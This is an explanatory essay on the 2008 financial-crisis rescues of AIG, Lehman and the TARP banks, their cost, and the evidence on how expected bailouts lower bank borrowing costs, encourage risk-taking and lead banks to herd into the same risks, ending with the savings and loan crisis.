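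The Fed first looked for private lenders for AIG. A group of banks worked through Monday night on a $75 billion loan that would have given them 79.9 percent of the company, then decided it was too risky even on those terms. On Tuesday the Fed concluded that AIG's bankruptcy would be catastrophic for the financial system and offered $85 billion under Section 13(3) in return for the same 79.9 percent stake. All but one of AIG's twelve directors voted to accept. This is the government's account, from its Supreme Court filing in a later lawsuit, *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Readler and colleagues, 2018).

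The loan to AIG carried 12 percent interest plus fees, and the company's chief executive had to resign. AIG's trading partners, including Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Société Générale, received full payment. Federal help eventually reached $182.3 billion.

### The panic and TARP

The harm from Lehman's failure spread first through money market funds, which savers and companies treated like bank accounts. One of the oldest, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On September 16 it announced that its shares, which were supposed to stay at a dollar each, were worth 97 cents. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. The funds then sold their commercial paper, the short-term debt with which large companies pay wages and suppliers, and companies outside the financial industry found it hard to borrow. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the disruption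 the worst in American markets since the Second World War. Bernanke later testified that twelve of the country's thirteen most important financial institutions had failed or were at risk of failing.

Policy changed within days. On September 19 the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, using a reserve meant for stabilizing the dollar, with what R Street calls "dubious legal justification but excellent practical effect". On September 21 the Fed let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch borrow from its facility for investment banks, access it had refused Lehman's London subsidiary a week earlier. In October the Fed began buying commercial paper, and the FDIC raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000.

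On September 29 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, and share prices plunged. Four days later it passed a revised bill, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the act also allowed it to buy any other financial instrument if the Secretary judged this necessary for stability. Paulson used that clause to buy preferred stock in banks. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo received $25 billion each, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $10 billion each.

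### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

Officials have explained their refusal to rescue Lehman in two ways. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for the failure. On October 7 he said for the first time that Lehman had too little collateral for the Fed to lend to it legally. He, Paulson and Geithner have said since then that they had no legal way to save it. In 2010 Bernanke told the inquiry commission that a rescue would have meant "breaking the law" and that he regretted his earlier testimony.

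Ball disputes this using Lehman's balance sheet. At the end of August, the firm reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other financial institutions thought it had overvalued its property and private-equity holdings by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. But $115 billion of its liabilities was unsecured debt that did not fall due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded cash at once and Lehman had been unable to sell anything, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion, and it could have pledged assets of about $570 billion. In a more realistic scenario, Ball estimates that $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing facility accepted as collateral.

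In the extreme case, the Fed would have lost money if the assets sold for less than 80 percent of Ball's valuation, and a panic could easily push prices below that. In the realistic case, the collateral could have lost almost a third of its value before the Fed took a loss.

Critics doubt the valuations. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, none of the bankers who met at the New York Fed that weekend believed Lehman's figure for its real estate. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the commission that he still could not say whether Lehman had been solvent. Bernanke thought that Lehman would have failed even with a loan, leaving taxpayers with losses of tens of billions of dollars. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball by two economists, questions whether the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm and whether a loan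 would have limited the crisis. Ball has the stronger legal argument, because Section 13(3) at the time required good security and did not mention solvency.

The officials' conduct before the bankruptcy also counts against their account. Ball found no evidence that anyone at the Fed had compared Lehman's collateral with its cash needs. When the commission asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure. Baxter testified that the Fed had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company.

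The AIG loan also weakens the claim that the law barred the Fed from lending to Lehman. Two days after turning Lehman away, the Fed lent against untraded shares in AIG's insurance subsidiaries. To justify the government's stake in AIG, Francisco and colleagues argued that the loan carried "an unprecedented degree of repayment risk", which the collateral did not eliminate. If the law allowed that loan, it is hard to see how it ruled out a less risky one to Lehman. AIG's insurers may have been sound businesses and Lehman's property of doubtful value, but the statute left such judgments to the Reserve Bank.

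Ball concludes that Paulson effectively made the decision to let Lehman fail, though only the Fed had the power to make it. Criticism of the earlier rescues had stung Paulson, who said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks that officials underestimated the damage. Bernanke says he knew the bankruptcy would be a calamity, but Ball finds this inconsistent with what Bernanke and his colleagues said just before it.

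In Bernanke's account, officials wanted to rescue Lehman but the law prevented them, while in Ball's they let it fail, expecting much less harm than followed. In neither account did officials foresee the full collateral harm and accept it to deter others, which limits what Lehman's failure can show about credible threats.

### Punishing a firm while rescuing it

AIG's shareholders kept about a fifth of their company, and its chief executive lost his job. The banks that took TARP capital got much easier terms. The Treasury's preferred stock paid a 5 percent dividend and came with warrants, which are rights to buy common stock later at a fixed price, but it gave the government no control. Existing shareholders kept their votes and most of their ownership, and the Treasury did not require banks to replace their chief executives. It kept the terms mild to attract healthy banks as well as weak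 ones, so that accepting capital would not mark a bank as failing.

Creditors did equally well under both arrangements. A government can take a failing firm's shares and dismiss its managers without hurting bystanders much, because the firm keeps paying its debts. The government cannot easily impose losses on creditors, because paying them stops the panic from spreading. The losses of Lehman's creditors set off the run on money market funds. The government could also, in principle, have punished managers criminally, but prosecutors brought few such cases.

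AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, thought the government had treated the company illegally. His firm, Starr International, which had been one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011 for more than $40 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. After a 37-day trial, Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, agreed with much of the complaint. Judge Wheeler found that Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend and charge interest but not to take a borrower's equity. He noted that Citibank and Morgan Stanley had paid only 3.25 to 3.5 percent on their loans, and he thought AIG was less to blame for the crisis than other large institutions were.

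Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing by keeping a fifth of the company. The government's lawyer said that if the Fed had wanted to harm AIG, "all it had to do was nothing". Wheeler was uneasy that this reasoning let a government rescuer impose almost any terms without paying damages.

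An appeals court threw out the case in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue. The court did not decide whether the Fed could take equity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

The government had a reasonable case for imposing harsh terms on AIG. Francisco and colleagues argued that the stake compensated taxpayers for the risk and limited the shareholders' windfall. They added that a cheaper loan would have encouraged other distressed firms to seek public money before private money. That last argument depends on treating firms consistently, but within a month large banks were receiving public capital on more generous terms than most private investors would have offered. Other firms could conclude that AIG was treated harshly because it needed help earlier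 than most.

### What the rescues cost

The Treasury paid out $444 billion through TARP, at a net cost of $31 billion (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). Aid to financial institutions produced a gain of $9 billion, even after a $15 billion loss on AIG, and investment partnerships earned $3 billion. Support for carmakers cost $12 billion, and programs to help homeowners avoid foreclosure cost $31 billion, nearly all of it grants that nobody had to repay. The government also calculates that it made $22.7 billion on AIG. That profit covers all the federal help, including the Fed's loan and the sale of the government's shares, while the $15 billion loss covers only the $68 billion that came through TARP.

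In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), Lucas estimates that the American rescues cost $498 billion, or 3.5 percent of the country's 2009 output. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac account for $311 billion of this and TARP for $90 billion. The Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that had insured mortgages too cheaply, accounts for another $60 billion, and the Fed's lending and the FDIC's guarantees account for most of the rest.

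The gap arises partly because she counts more programs, but mostly because she measures the help at *fair value*, meaning what it was worth when the government gave it. Suppose the Treasury pays $100 for bank stock that has a 70 percent chance of being worth $120 and a 30 percent chance of being worth $20. The stock will be worth $90 on average. A private investor would pay less, perhaps $75, because the bad outcome would come in a deep recession, when money is scarcest. The Treasury has then given the bank $25. If the economy recovers, the accounts will later show a $20 profit, but the Treasury still took a risk that the bank didn't fully pay for.

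Whether the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows a cost or a profit depends on the accounting method. Lucas estimates the fair-value cost at $311 billion, but in cash terms the Treasury had gained $58 billion by 2014, having paid the two companies $187 billion and received $245 billion in dividends. The outcome of TARP also once looked uncertain. In April 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected the program to cost $356 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*.

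Fair value is the better measure of what officials gave away, since they could not know that markets would recover, but it is less certain than a cash total. The $311 billion depends on a model of mortgage defaults, and the $90 billion includes a rough allowance for payments the Treasury had not yet made. Prices in a panic may also exaggerate risk. If so, a government able to wait for recovery gives away less than an estimate based on those prices.

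Lucas thinks the total cost was large enough to ask whether taxpayers could have been better protected, but small enough that abolishing bailouts altogether might cost more than it saved. The rescued firms' unsecured creditors received most of the benefit at the time. Shareholders had gained mainly in the years before the crisis, when the expectation of a rescue let their companies borrow more cheaply.

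## What an expected rescue is worth, and what it does to risk-taking

A bank that is expected to be rescued can borrow more cheaply, so the guarantee saves it money every year even if the government never pays anything.

Lenders charge a bank more than they charge a safe government because the bank might not repay them. The difference is the *credit spread*, usually given in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The IMF (2014), which monitors the world's financial system, describes the spread as the chance that a bank gets into trouble multiplied by the loss its lenders would then expect. If a rescue would repay lenders in full, the formula is:

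spread = *q* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *q* is the yearly chance that the bank gets into trouble, *p* is the chance that the government would rescue it, and *L* is the share of their money that lenders would lose without a rescue.

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of getting into trouble each year, and its lenders would then lose half their money without a rescue. If they expect no rescue, they charge 100 basis points for that risk. If they are 90 percent sure of one, they charge 10. On $1 trillion of debt, the bank saves $9 billion a year.

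### Why protected debt makes risk attractive

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debt of 90, and its managers act for its shareholders. A safe plan would turn the assets into 105. A risky plan would turn them into either 130 or 60, with equal chance, which averages 95, or 10 less than the safe plan. For simplicity, lenders charge only enough interest to cover the losses they expect.

If the government guarantees the debt, lenders ask for 90 back whichever plan the bank chooses. The safe plan leaves shareholders with 15. The risky plan leaves them with 40 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. That is 20 on average, 5 more than the safe plan, so they choose the risky one. If it fails, the government has to supply the missing 30, which costs taxpayers 15 on average.

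Without a guarantee, lenders to a bank with the risky plan know that half the time they will get only 60, so they demand 120 when the plan succeeds. That leaves shareholders with 10 in the good outcome and 5 on average, so they prefer the safe plan.

Shareholders can prefer the risky plan even when a rescue is uncertain. If lenders think the chance of a rescue is 50%, they demand 100, and the risky plan is worth 15 to shareholders, the same as the safe one. If the chance is any higher, shareholders prefer the risky plan.

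Lenders can discipline the bank in this way only if they can see what it is doing. A bank might promise to follow the safe plan, borrow at 90, and then switch to the risky plan, leaving its lenders to bear the loss. Lenders can protect themselves by watching the bank closely and lending for short periods, but those who expect a rescue have less reason to do either.

### Three ways to measure the guarantee

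Economists have to estimate what a large bank would pay to borrow if its lenders were sure that no rescue would come, because nobody can observe it. The IMF compared three ways of making this estimate.

The simplest way to estimate the value of an expected rescue is to compare the bond spreads of large and small banks. By this measure, large banks in advanced economies saved about 25 basis points on average between 2003 and 2013. In the United States, however, large banks paid higher spreads than other banks in most of those years, and some people have taken this as proof that the expected rescue was worth nothing.

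The IMF considers this comparison misleading. Large American banks had more debt relative to their capital and issued longer-term bonds, both of which raise the spread. When the IMF compared them only with banks that had similar debt levels, the large banks did have an advantage. But a large bank might borrow cheaply because it is efficient and well diversified, rather than because investors expect a rescue.

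Moral hazard can also hide part of the guarantee's value. Suppose the bank in the first example responds to its protection by doubling its chance of trouble to 4 percent. Its spread rises from 10 to 20 basis points. Without the guarantee it would pay 200, so the guarantee saves it 180. Comparing it with a careful, unprotected bank that pays 100 would show a saving of only 80.

A second method uses credit ratings. The rating agency Fitch gives a bank one rating that includes any help it might receive and another for the bank standing alone. Economists estimate how much expected government support raises the overall rating, then use the historical relationship between ratings and bond spreads to convert that increase into basis points. The method's main weakness is that agencies base their view of support on past rescues and are slow to change it.

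The third method uses credit default swaps, the kind of insurance against a borrower's default that AIG sold. Shareholders usually lose everything when a bank fails, even if the government saves its creditors. Share prices therefore reflect the chance of failure but not the protection of creditors. Economists can use them to calculate what insurance on the bank's debt would cost if no rescue were possible. If that figure is 100 basis points and the insurance sells for 40, investors value the guarantee at 60. This method understates the guarantee if shareholders expect help too, as many could after TARP. Swap prices are also unreliable in a panic.

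The IMF's estimates for large banks in 2013, in basis points, were:

| | From default insurance | From credit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 90 | 60 |
| Japan | 60 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 |
| United States | 15 | 15 |

The methods agree on the United States, but for Japan and the United Kingdom one estimate is two to three times the other. In dollars, the estimates for 2011 and 2012 ranged from $15 billion to $70 billion a year for the largest American banks and from $90 billion to $300 billion for those in the euro area. The estimates show that the guarantee was large, but they are too far apart to measure it precisely.

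The ratings can also be used to estimate the value of expected support to a bank already close to distress. In the United States, this was about 75 basis points in 2013, five times the average for large banks. The IMF found that this value had changed little since before the crisis. Most of the fall in the average since 2009 therefore came from banks becoming healthier, and investors still thought a rescue was likely if a bank got into trouble.

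### What large American banks saved

If lenders expect the government to rescue a bank, they should care less about how risky it is. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton tested this in *The End of Market Discipline?* (2016), using American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. Their main measure of risk was *distance to default*, which compares the gap between a firm's assets and its debts with how much the value of those assets fluctuates.

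A one-standard-deviation improvement in this measure reduced the spread by 105 basis points at mid-sized financial firms, but by only 21 at the largest tenth of financial firms. Outside finance, the reduction was almost the same at mid-sized firms (56 basis points) and the largest ones (49). Bond investors therefore responded to risk at large companies in general, but much less at large financial ones. Acharya and colleagues estimate that large financial firms saved about 30 basis points on average, or $30 billion a year, and more than $100 billion a year during the crisis.

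Events in 2008 support the idea that these differences came from expected rescues. After the Bear Stearns rescue, spreads fell more at large financial firms than at small ones and became less sensitive to risk. The opposite happened after Lehman's bankruptcy. In the IMF's figures, the value of the guarantee to American investment banks dropped to zero in the month after Lehman failed.

In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found a less stable advantage. Its economists ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, comparing a banking group with $1 trillion in assets to one with $10 billion and the same credit risk. For 2008, the larger group paid less to borrow in all 42 models, by 17 to 630 basis points. For 2013, the results ranged from 196 basis points less to 63 more, and the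 larger group paid more in 30 of the 42 models.

The 2013 results depended heavily on how the economists defined size. When they separated groups above and below $50 billion in assets, the larger group paid at least 161 basis points less, but when they used total assets, it paid at least 23 basis points more.

GAO's economists also asked what would have happened in 2013 if banks had been as risky as they were in 2008. In most models, the larger banks' funding advantage returned. This follows from the formula for the spread, because a guarantee is worth little when nobody expects the bank to fail. A small funding advantage in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that investors have stopped expecting rescues.

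### Has the guarantee shrunk?

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, gave regulators a procedure for imposing losses on the creditors of a large financial firm that fails. Acharya and colleagues at first found that its passage had not significantly changed investors' expectations of a rescue. After updating their paper with data to 2020, they found that bond investors had been as sensitive to risk at large financial firms as at small ones since 2012 (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022). Investors may have waited to see how regulators would apply the law.

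Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, also find that the guarantee has weakened. They built a model of how investors value a bank and fitted it to the accounts and market prices of six of the largest American banks. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would not rescue such a bank if it approached insolvency. The chance of no rescue rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and later reached 20 percent. On average, the model still implies an 87 percent chance of a rescue.

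When the chance of a rescue fell from 95 to 87 percent, the chance of no rescue rose from 5 to 13 percent. Lenders charge for that second chance, so in the formula for the spread, the change multiplies a bank's borrowing cost by 2.6. Berndt and colleagues' estimate is close to this. They find that the banks' wholesale borrowing costs are about 170 percent higher than before the crisis, or 2.7 times as high, for the same risk of insolvency.

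A lower chance of rescue could change behavior much less than it changes borrowing costs. In the example of the two plans, the risky plan is worth 19.6 to shareholders if the chance of a rescue is 95 percent and 19.0 if it is 87 percent. The safe plan is worth 15, so they choose the risky plan in both cases. Real banks choose among many plans, and higher borrowing costs will deter them from some of the less attractive gambles. Still, creditors who are 87 percent sure of a rescue bear only a small part of the risk.

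Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, asks why large American banks have paid more to borrow since 2010. Their credit spreads stayed high even after the chance of default implied by option prices fell back to its earlier level, so lenders must have expected to lose more in a default. That loss rose from about 10 percent of their money before the crisis to about 30 percent for much of the 2010s, and was still around 20 percent in 2020.

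Falasconi attributes the 34-basis-point rise in spreads to three changes: a lower expected chance of rescue added 28 points, weaker bank finances added 18, and stricter capital rules subtracted 12. This breakdown depends on a model of how banks would have behaved if rescues had remained as likely as before, which nobody can observe. In the same model, lower rescue expectations account for about half of the increase in the extra return that banks require for holding risky assets. This suggests that the change affected banks' behavior as well as their borrowing costs.

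*Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2017, finds less improvement than Berndt and colleagues do. It reports that expectations of a rescue peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure, then returned to their pre-crisis level once Dodd-Frank was under way. Berndt and colleagues put them well below that level.

Option prices suggest that the Dodd-Frank Act even strengthened the guarantee for some banks. *What can volatility smiles tell us about the too big to fail problem* finds that after the crisis investors saw a lasting increase in the risk of extreme losses at American banks, except at those the law designated as systemically important. It attributes this difference to the designation, which gave investors a list of banks the government would save. But the designated banks also faced stricter rules, which could have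 made extreme losses less likely even if investors expected no rescue.

### Do guarantees cause banks to take more risk?

Banks that are likely to receive support tend to be riskier. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, finds that they have more debt relative to their capital and more money in risky assets. Lehman's failure reduced this tendency only briefly. However, the correlation is hard to interpret because governments may be more likely to support banks that were already risky.

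Germany provided a better test when it had to withdraw a guarantee for reasons unrelated to the banks' health. Until 2001 the state guaranteed all the debts of the country's savings banks. Commercial banks complained that this was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end it. Debt that the savings banks issued after July 2005 would not be guaranteed.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compares 452 German savings banks with 877 other German banks from 1996 to 2006. After the decision to end their public guarantees, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers and relied less on debt whose price depends most on risk. Their bond yields rose right after the announcement, while other banks' yields did not.

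An earlier version of the paper, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), reports the size of the changes. The average borrower's credit score, which the researchers calculated from the borrower's own accounts, improved by 7.7 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. The remaining customers paid 88 basis points more in interest although they were safer. Savings banks that had benefited most from the guarantee reduced their risk the most. The other banks' credit risk tended to rise during Germany's recession of 2002 and 2003, so general caution cannot explain the change.

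Houben (2014) points out in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, a digest of the study, that both groups of banks raised their capital ratios after 2001, so not everything the savings banks did was a response to losing the guarantee. The experiment was also unusually clean because the savings banks were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, and investors had less reason to expect a rescue once the written guarantee had gone. If a government renounced rescues of a giant bank, expectations would probably change much less.

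German banks have also received rescues that no law promised them. Their banking associations' insurance funds sometimes put capital into a troubled member, and sometimes the member had to merge with a healthier bank instead. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, collected every such case from 1995 to 2006 among 3,517 banks. In an average year, about 8 percent of banks were in distress, and roughly three-quarters of those received capital.

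Dam and Koetter estimated each bank's chance of a rescue, partly from political conditions in its region, and then tested whether banks with a better chance took more risk. They could not simply compare rescued banks with others, because a rescued bank is in trouble by definition. In the published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), raising the expectation of rescue by two standard deviations, from fairly low to fairly high, increases the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

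This method works only if regional politics affects a bank's risk solely by changing its chance of a rescue. That might not be true if, for example, local politicians press banks to lend to struggling employers. If the estimate is right, though, the effect is large, with distress becoming about 40 percent more common.

The 2011 version also tested whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, weakened it. Penalties helped somewhat, and warnings made no difference. A supervisor who cannot credibly threaten to close a bank may therefore still be able to influence the people who run it.

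In the United States, TARP is harder to study because the Treasury chose which applicants to fund. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura tried to address this problem in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014) by using banks' political connections, which affected their chances of approval. They found that recipients made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within the same broad class of assets. Regulatory capital ratios did not reflect this change, so the banks looked safer even though their risk of default increased.

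Forssbæck and Nielsen examined how TARP affected creditors at 123 American banking groups between 2004 and 2013. They looked at subordinated debt, whose holders are among the last creditors to be repaid and should therefore watch a bank closely. Where a bailout was more likely, the price of this debt depended less on the bank's risk. The effect disappeared when they left out the largest banks, so creditors of smaller banks seem not to have treated TARP as a promise of future protection.

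### When a guarantee makes a bank more careful

A guarantee can also give a bank a reason to avoid risk. A bank that can expect to borrow cheaply for years is worth more to its owners, who lose that future income if it fails. Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati applied this argument to bailouts in 2003. Gropp and colleagues explain that theory alone cannot settle whether this effect outweighs moral hazard.

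A simple version of Dam and Koetter's formula for a bank's value shows how much an expected rescue can be worth. Suppose a bank earns 1 a year, and its owners discount future income at 10 percent a year. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of an economic disaster that would destroy the bank however carefully it was run. Without rescues, the bank is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5. If the government promises to save it from such disasters, it is worth 1/0.1, or 10.

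The bank now considers a gamble that would add 2 percentage points to its chance of failing this year through its own fault. If the government would not rescue it from that kind of failure, the gamble costs the owners 2 percent of the bank's value. That is 0.1 if the government never rescues the bank, but 0.2 if it rescues the bank in disasters, so protection against bad luck doubles the owners' cost of recklessness.

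The result changes if the government cannot tell bad luck from recklessness. Suppose it rescues the bank and leaves the owners in place in half of all failures, whatever the cause. The bank is then worth about 6.7, but the owners lose it only half the time when a gamble goes wrong. The gamble costs them 0.067, less than it would without rescues. If the government always rescued the bank on these terms, the gamble would cost them nothing.

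A guarantee is therefore more likely to encourage caution when it covers only events outside the bank's control. It can also encourage caution if it protects creditors but not owners. In the example of the two plans, suppose shareholders would lose the bank if the gamble failed. They would choose the safe plan if the bank's future was worth more than 10 to them. Moral hazard is stronger when owners expect to keep the bank after a rescue, or when the bank is already so weak that its future is worth little to them.

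How a government withdraws a guarantee matters for the same reason. Germany's Landesbanken, large regional banks owned by states and savings banks, lost their guarantee under the same ruling as the savings banks. Their credit ratings fell and their future business became less valuable, according to Hainz, an economist at the ifo Institute who studied their lending. But they could still issue guaranteed bonds for four more years. During that time, their owners had less to lose from a failure, and buyers of the guaranteed bonds still had no reason to worry about one. Announcing the end of a guarantee years in advance may therefore increase risk-taking before reducing it.

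## Too many to fail: why firms take the same risks

A government that would let any one small bank fail may still rescue a hundred of them if they all fail in the same month. Economists call this problem *too many to fail*. A bank too small to expect a rescue on its own can make one more likely by taking the same risks as other banks.

### Who buys a failed bank?

When one bank fails, a healthy competitor can usually buy it. Its borrowers still deal with experienced bankers, and the state pays little or nothing. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer showed why this stops working when many banks fail together. The regulator then does better to rescue some or all of them, and banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as each other.

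Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007) examines how the price of failed banks changes as more banks fail. Surviving banks can buy failed ones only with their recent profits. When there are few failures, survivors bid the price up to full value. Beyond a certain number of failures, they run short of cash, and each further failure lowers the price. Eventually the price falls enough to attract outside investors, who have money but manage loans less well than banks do.

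The regulator can now sell to outsiders, which wastes part of what the loans are worth, or leave the old owners in charge. The second option avoids that waste but gives up the sale proceeds, so the regulator needs more public money to repay insured depositors. When prices have fallen far enough, rescuing the old owners costs society less than selling. This is another time-inconsistent policy, since the regulator would have liked banks to believe that no rescue would come.

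### An example with two banks

Suppose there are only two banks, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If both fail, the government rescues them, which is worth 10 to each bank's shareholders. If only one fails, its shareholders get nothing and the survivor gains *G* by buying it. The banks can lend to different industries, so that their failures are independent, or to the same industry, so that they always fail together.

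| | Different industries | Same industry |
|---|---|---|
| Both banks fail | 4% | 20% |
| Only the first fails | 16% | 0% |
| Only the second fails | 16% | 0% |
| Neither fails | 64% | 80% |

Lending to the same industry as the other bank raises a bank's chance of a rescue by 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.16 × 10, or 1.6. But the bank loses its 16 percent chance of surviving alone and buying the other bank, which was worth 0.16 × *G*. The bank therefore gains from herding if *G* is less than 10. If *G* is 6, for example, it gives up 0.96 to gain 1.6.

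Neither bank is more likely to fail than before, so a supervisor who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong. But the two are now five times as likely to fail together, the only outcome that requires public money.

Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. In the example, a small bank's *G* would be low because it could rarely afford to buy a large competitor. The usual worry is about the largest banks, but they have less need to herd because they can expect a rescue whatever the others do.

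Banks can end up taking the same risks without conspiring. The Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail* gives an example in which every bank but one holds Florida mortgages. If the last bank buys New York mortgages and those default, it fails alone and gets no help. If it buys Florida mortgages and those default, the whole system is in danger and the government steps in. The last bank therefore buys Florida mortgages too, even if the two states are equally risky.

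### Cheap credit for everyone

A government can also rescue banks without choosing which ones to save. It can cut interest rates, guarantee debts or lend against poor collateral, all of which make borrowing cheaper for many firms at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies what happens when banks expect this kind of help.

In their account, cheap credit has three drawbacks. Savers earn less, which in effect subsidizes banks that need to borrow. Some of the money funds projects that aren't worth doing. And the next crisis becomes more likely, because banks rely on short-term loans again and the central bank has lost credibility. The subsidy grows with the amount that troubled banks borrow, but the other two drawbacks are much the same whether five banks are in trouble or fifty. A central bank will therefore accept them only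 when many banks are in trouble.

Suppose there are 20 identical banks, each wanting to complete as much lending as it can, and a 20 percent chance of a crisis. A cautious bank keeps enough cash to survive a crisis unaided, which limits its lending to 130. A bold bank keeps no spare cash, borrows short-term and lends 150. If credit stays expensive during a crisis, the bold bank has to abandon all of its projects when one comes, so it completes only 120 on average.

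Saving each bold bank is worth 3 to the public after deducting the savers' subsidy, but cutting rates has fixed costs of 30. If the other 19 banks are cautious, the central bank won't cut rates to save one bold bank, so the twentieth bank chooses caution, which lets it complete 130 rather than 120. If the other 19 are bold, saving them is worth 57, so the central bank cuts rates. The twentieth bank then chooses to be bold too, because it can complete 150 rather than 130.

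Economists call such choices *strategic complements*, meaning that each firm gains more from an action when others take it too. The banks in this example could all be cautious or all take risks, and in either case none would want to change alone. Farhi and Tirole show that the public is better off when banks expect no help, while the bankers prefer the outcome in which banks expect it.

When banks in the model can also choose the circumstances in which they might fail, they all choose the same ones. Standard finance theory predicts otherwise, because an investment that does well when everything else does badly is especially valuable. But in the model, a bank can borrow cheaply if the other banks lose money at the same time, and has to pay market rates if it loses money alone.

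The two models differ on how much a survivor gains. Farhi and Tirole assume that only a bank's own managers can run its projects, so a healthy bank has no advantage in buying a failed one. In the two-bank example, that would make *G* zero. Acharya and Yorulmazer's assumption looks more realistic for ordinary failures. They cite research on American banks that failed in the late 1980s, which found that selling a failed bank to another bank preserved value that liquidation destroyed.

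Many banks took the same risk before 2008 by setting up off-balance-sheet companies that held long-term assets and financed them with commercial paper maturing in less than a month on average. According to figures that Farhi and Tirole quote, in January 2007 this commercial paper amounted to 77 percent of Citibank's equity and 201 percent of ABN Amro's. But the arrangement also exploited a gap in the capital rules, so it would have attracted banks even if they had expected no bailout.

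### Do governments wait when many banks are weak?

Brown and Dinç (2011) tested the government's side of the argument in *Too Many to Fail*. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions bought 32.

Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close a weak bank when the country's other banks were also weak. When the capital of the other banks went from fairly weak (the 25th percentile) to fairly strong (the 75th), the rate at which governments took over or closed banks rose by 15 to 40 percent. They estimated the chances of failure and merger together, because a bank that disappears in a merger can no longer fail, and weak banks may be more likely to merge.

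Governments closed fewer banks when the other banks were weak, which helps to rule out the possibility that this weakness merely reflected a bad economy. In that case, governments should have closed more. The effect remained after Brown and Dinç accounted for economic growth, banking crises and each bank's size.

Supervisors have other reasons to delay. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) mention the wish to hide past mistakes, the fear of starting a panic and pressure from elections. Brown and Dinç accounted for elections. They also tried to test for fear of panic by checking whether banks with a public credit rating, whose troubles would surprise nobody, were treated differently, and found that they were not. The effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits, which suggests that a shortage of money mattered more.

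Brown and Dinç found a larger effect for bigger banks, but their sample included only the ten largest in each country, so they could not tell how regulators treated truly small ones. They counted only takeovers and closures because governments often conceal emergency loans and other support. They did not establish whether bankers had expected this leniency and taken the same risks as one another to get it.

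### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages with rates fixed for decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the separate fund that insured thrift deposits had $6.3 billion.

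Federal policy, not the hope of a rescue, had steered all of these thrifts into the same kind of loan. But so many failed together that their regulator could not afford to close them. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public.

The regulator therefore lowered thrifts' capital requirements and relaxed the accounting rules. It also encouraged healthy thrifts to take over insolvent ones by offering them favorable accounting instead of money. Suppose a failed thrift had $100,000 of deposits and mortgages with a face value of $100,000 that were now worth $80,000. The buyer could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over 40 years, at $500 a year. It could also count the mortgages' return to face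 value as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Taking over the insolvent thrift thus added $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profits for about a decade.

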